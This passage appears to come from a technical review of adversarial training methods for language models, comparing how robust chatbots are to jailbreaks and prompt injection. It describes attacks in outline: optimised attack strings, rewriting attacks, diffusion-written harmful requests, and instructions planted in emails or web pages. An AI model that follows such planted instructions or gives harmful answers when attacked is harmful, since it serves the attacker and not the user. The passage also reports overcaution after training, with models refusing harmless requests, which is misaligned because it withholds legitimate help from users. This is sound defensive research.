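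The variants from GPT-5.2 did best throughout. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, though, most of the gain again appears even on unaltered inputs. Llama-2 gained 12.7 points on unaltered inputs and 14.0 on inputs with deleted letters. The small Llama showed the clearest gain in robustness on TweetQA, where it improved by 1.7 points on unaltered inputs, 7.4 with neighbouring-key typos and 14.4 with Cyrillic lookalike letters.

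With only 200 examples, any new wording is useful, and GPT-5.2 supplies five or ten new wordings per example while FreeLB supplies none. Testing whether picking the worst variant matters would require training another model on variants picked at random. Ivgi and Berant's results on BERT suggest the difference would be fairly small, since a dozen random substitutions per text captured much of the benefit of an attack. The test inputs also contained random errors, so these scores do not measure resistance to an attacker.

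### When the right answer is a refusal

Most adversarial training of chatbots is instead meant to make them refuse harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explicitly contrasts this goal with classification, where a robust model gives the same label after a small change to the text. A chatbot is robust if it produces no harmful output, however the request is worded.

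An attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of any original text. An attack that adds a long fictional scenario is as legitimate a test as one that adds a typo, provided that the output is harmful. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This goal also introduces a new failure, in which a model reaches a perfect score by refusing everything, because refusal is always correct in a set of harmful requests. A sentiment classifier that always answers "positive" would be wrong on half the examples in a balanced dataset.

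An early method, R2D2, trained a chatbot on text strings that an attack had optimised. Finding one such string took about 2,570 passes through the network. In 2024, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues described a method they call continuous adversarial training in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. It replaces the strings with shifts of the request's embeddings, which take 20 passes to find.

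Let $e$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. The inner search looks for the shift that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\delta),$$

where the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each token's shift $\delta_i$ separately. The search takes ten steps, and $\varepsilon$ is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The model then minimises

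$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid e+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{utility}}}_{\text{ordinary requests}}.$$

The toward loss raises the probability of the refusal, which in this study is always the same short apology. The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The utility loss, which is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, discourages the model from refusing everything.

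The away loss needs a limit because a logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the total loss by 4.6, as much as raising the refusal's probability from 0.01 to 1. The model could keep lowering the loss this way long after the harmful answer's probability had become negligible, while its other abilities got worse. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten both losses beyond a cut-off. They also propose a variant, CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations for training. It compares the probabilities of both answers with those the original model gives them on the unaltered request, which keeps the new model close to the original.

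They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, continuous training reduced a gradient-guided attack's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%. This attack adds a string to the request. Another attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 90% of the time before training and 77.5% after. On Phi-3-mini, the rewriting attack succeeded 40% of the time both before and after training. With CAPO, the rewriting attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time on Mistral-7B and never on Phi-3-mini.

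The shifts seem to cause the gains, since training a small Gemma model with CAPO but without the shifts gave no robustness. These results are more encouraging than those for encoders, where embedding-space training gained a few points against TextFooler. But to refuse, a model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, whereas to answer a question it also needs details that a typo may have obscured.

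### A theory of why embedding shifts help

An attacker can only send text, so it is not obvious why training on shifted vectors should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model.

In their setting, a prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear regression problem, followed by a new input whose $y$ the model has to predict. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. It first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W$. Training shifts the embeddings $Wx_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$, while the attacker at test time changes the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the attacked model's expected squared error is at most of the order of

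$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} \;+\; \text{a constant}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Because $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, larger shifts in training lower the limit on the error. If $W$ has two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction is 2 with no shifts, 1 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.12 with $\varepsilon = 2$.

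This links the two kinds of attack because $W$ turns any change to an input into a change to its embedding. Fu and Wang argue that real language models work similarly, since looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector. However, the proof assumes normally distributed inputs and minimises an upper bound on the training loss. It also treats $\varepsilon$ separately from the singular values, although training with a different $\varepsilon$ can change them. Taken literally, the result implies that larger shifts are always better, but in practice shifts that are too large ruin a model, as happened in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The result makes the mechanism plausible but cannot predict how well a particular chatbot will resist a rewritten request.

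Because very large and very small singular values both weaken the bound, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values. With this penalty, Vicuna-7B kept far more of its answer quality than with the standard method, and Llama-2-7B became harder to attack, but Llama-3.1-8B lost more quality. The new method also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the standard method, and a lower weight would be expected to preserve quality even without the penalty. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect, so these experiments give the theory little support.

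### Requests that the training data missed

To explain why translated or past-tense requests can still get past trained models that resist elaborate attack strings, Hu and colleagues separate two kinds of error. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over all the requests that people might make. In practice it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta} L(e_i+\delta)$$

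over $n$ requests in a dataset. Local search error arises when the search misses the most damaging shift around one of these requests. Coverage error arises when the $n$ requests do not represent the ways people actually ask. A request in the past tense can lie far from every training example, so no improvement in the search around those examples will reach it.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more starting points. A diffusion language model can fill in hidden tokens in any order, so it can take a harmful answer and fill in requests that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each type of harm and kept the 16 per type that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600. They then applied continuous adversarial training to those requests.

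They compared DAT with continuous training on the original dataset and with MixAT, a 2025 method that combines text attacks with embedding shifts. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 harmful behaviours. The last column shows the percentage of requests that the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Added string | Rewriting | Random variations | Diffusion-written | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
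|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion data, no shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
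| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

The results for Llama support the distinction. Continuous training alone stops random variations but not diffusion-written requests. Training on diffusion data without shifts does the reverse, and only the combination stops both. Training on more effective generated requests also helps. Diffusion-written attacks succeeded 61% of the time after training on the 16 least effective requests for each type of harm, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective, at a similar level of helpfulness.

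But DAT outperforms the other methods mainly on one attack, and the technique behind that attack was also used to write DAT's training requests, although for a different set of harmful behaviours. Continuous training and MixAT did about as well as DAT against the other attacks in the table. Hu and colleagues did not test translated or past-tense requests, so DAT may not fix the failure that motivated it. Tamber and colleagues' combined training of scoring models had a similar limitation.

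Hu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the ideal loss and the loss on diffusion-written requests is at most $2M\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how much the distribution of generated requests differs from that of real ones, and $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss. The bound gives no guarantee without a finite $M$, but the loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which are unbounded, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had used.

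The measured strength of a defence depends heavily on which requests the test includes. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested a Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT on direct requests, human-written attacks and two kinds of automatic attack, and found an average success rate of 3.1% across the four categories. The requests in the table written by a diffusion model succeeded 77% of the time against a model from the same family trained with the same method.

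Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN, gives more weight to training requests with a high loss. In its main form, the weight of request $i$ is proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$, where $L_i$ is its loss. If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 55% at $\tau = 10$. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training. Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Mistral-7B lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. Since WARDEN only changes the weights of requests already in the dataset, it cannot correct a coverage error.

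### Refusing too much

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, including safe ones, so the rate is hard to interpret without a measure of helpfulness. On XSTest, continuous training reduced the share of safe requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 66.0% to 46.4%. DAT had the same effect, so its advantage over continuous training on Llama does not come from refusing more. On Qwen2.5-14B, more refusals might explain part of DAT's advantage, because the DAT model answered 46.4% of the safe requests and the continuously trained model answered 54.4%.

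Tests of knowledge barely detect this harm. Llama scored 63.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU before continuous training and 63.7% after. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such tests usually omit the chat template, the markers that software places around a user's message. A model can learn to refuse most messages inside the template and still choose the right options without it.

They checked for this with 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in the training data, which are mostly commands. A Zephyr-7B model trained on attack strings with R2D2 answered only 17 of them, while a continuously trained one answered 39. The R2D2 model had apparently learned to associate commands with harmful requests. It refused to tell a story when the user gave a command but agreed when the user asked politely. A polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request, so relying on grammar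 made the model both less useful and less safe. Continuous training can also make a model overcautious. Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of the harmless requests before continuous training and 65% after.

The quality of the remaining answers can also fall. Fu and Wang had a language model compare chatbots' answers with those of an older reference model. After continuous training, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 86.0% to 45.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell much less, from 91.1% to 77.1%. All the models were trained with the same shift size and the same weight on the adversarial loss, which probably suited some better than others.

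Stronger emphasis on hard examples can make overcaution worse. One version of WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another version reduced the rate to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as ordinary continuous training did.

### Ignoring instructions inserted into a text

Prompt injection is closer to the inserted-text perturbations that classifiers face. An attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page that a user asks an AI agent to work with. The agent should respond as if the planted text were absent, so every altered input has a specific correct answer, and a blanket refusal would be wrong.

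Chen and colleagues tried the low-compute embedding approach on this problem in October 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answering the user's request over answering the planted instruction. In the embedding version, they inserted ten adjustable vectors into the planted text and optimised them to make the model follow the planted instruction. They tested three positions for the vectors (scattered through the planted text, between its sentences and at its end), each with five or ten optimisation steps.

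| Training | Attack success rate (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Fixed text | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Scattered vectors, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Scattered vectors, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| At the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
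| At the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

None of the six configurations improved on training with fixed text. More optimisation steps made the model harder to fool but less capable. The loss was greatest when the vectors were placed between sentences, with the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falling by about 20 points.

The test favours the fixed-text version, because the attacks in this table are similar fixed templates. Attacks that adapt to the model broke that version 85% to 95% of the time, and Chen and colleagues don't report testing the embedding versions against such attacks. The experiment also covers only one model, and adding new vectors differs from shifting the embeddings of existing tokens. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that what works for refusals will work for other tasks.

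Searching for damaging text worked much better. For each training example, a language model proposed instructions to plant, a judge scored the responses, and the search kept the best of 240 attempts against the current version of the model being trained. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The success rate of a different search, which could make 800 attempts, fell from 89.1% to 29.2%.

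A change to the loss lowered it further, to 12.3%. The earlier loss, DPO, keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on the altered text, which is exactly where the original is easy to fool. SecPO compares it with the original model's behaviour on the unaltered text instead. Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the input with the planted instruction, $y_w$ the answer to the user and $y_l$ the answer to the attacker. With $p_0$ for the original model, $\sigma$ for the logistic function and a constant $\beta$, the loss is

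$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO has $x'$ in the denominators as well. LEAF used a similar idea for CLIP, training the network to give an altered caption the same vector as the original.

The model kept its general abilities, averaging 46.9% before training and 47.5% after on six tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following. One likely reason is that every training example rewarded a useful answer, whereas training for refusals rewards the same apology each time. Chen and colleagues also reused the 19,157 altered texts from this run to train Qwen3.6-27B, without a new search. The success rate of the 800-attempt search fell to 13.3%, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text with DPO, and the average on the six tests was again almost unchanged.
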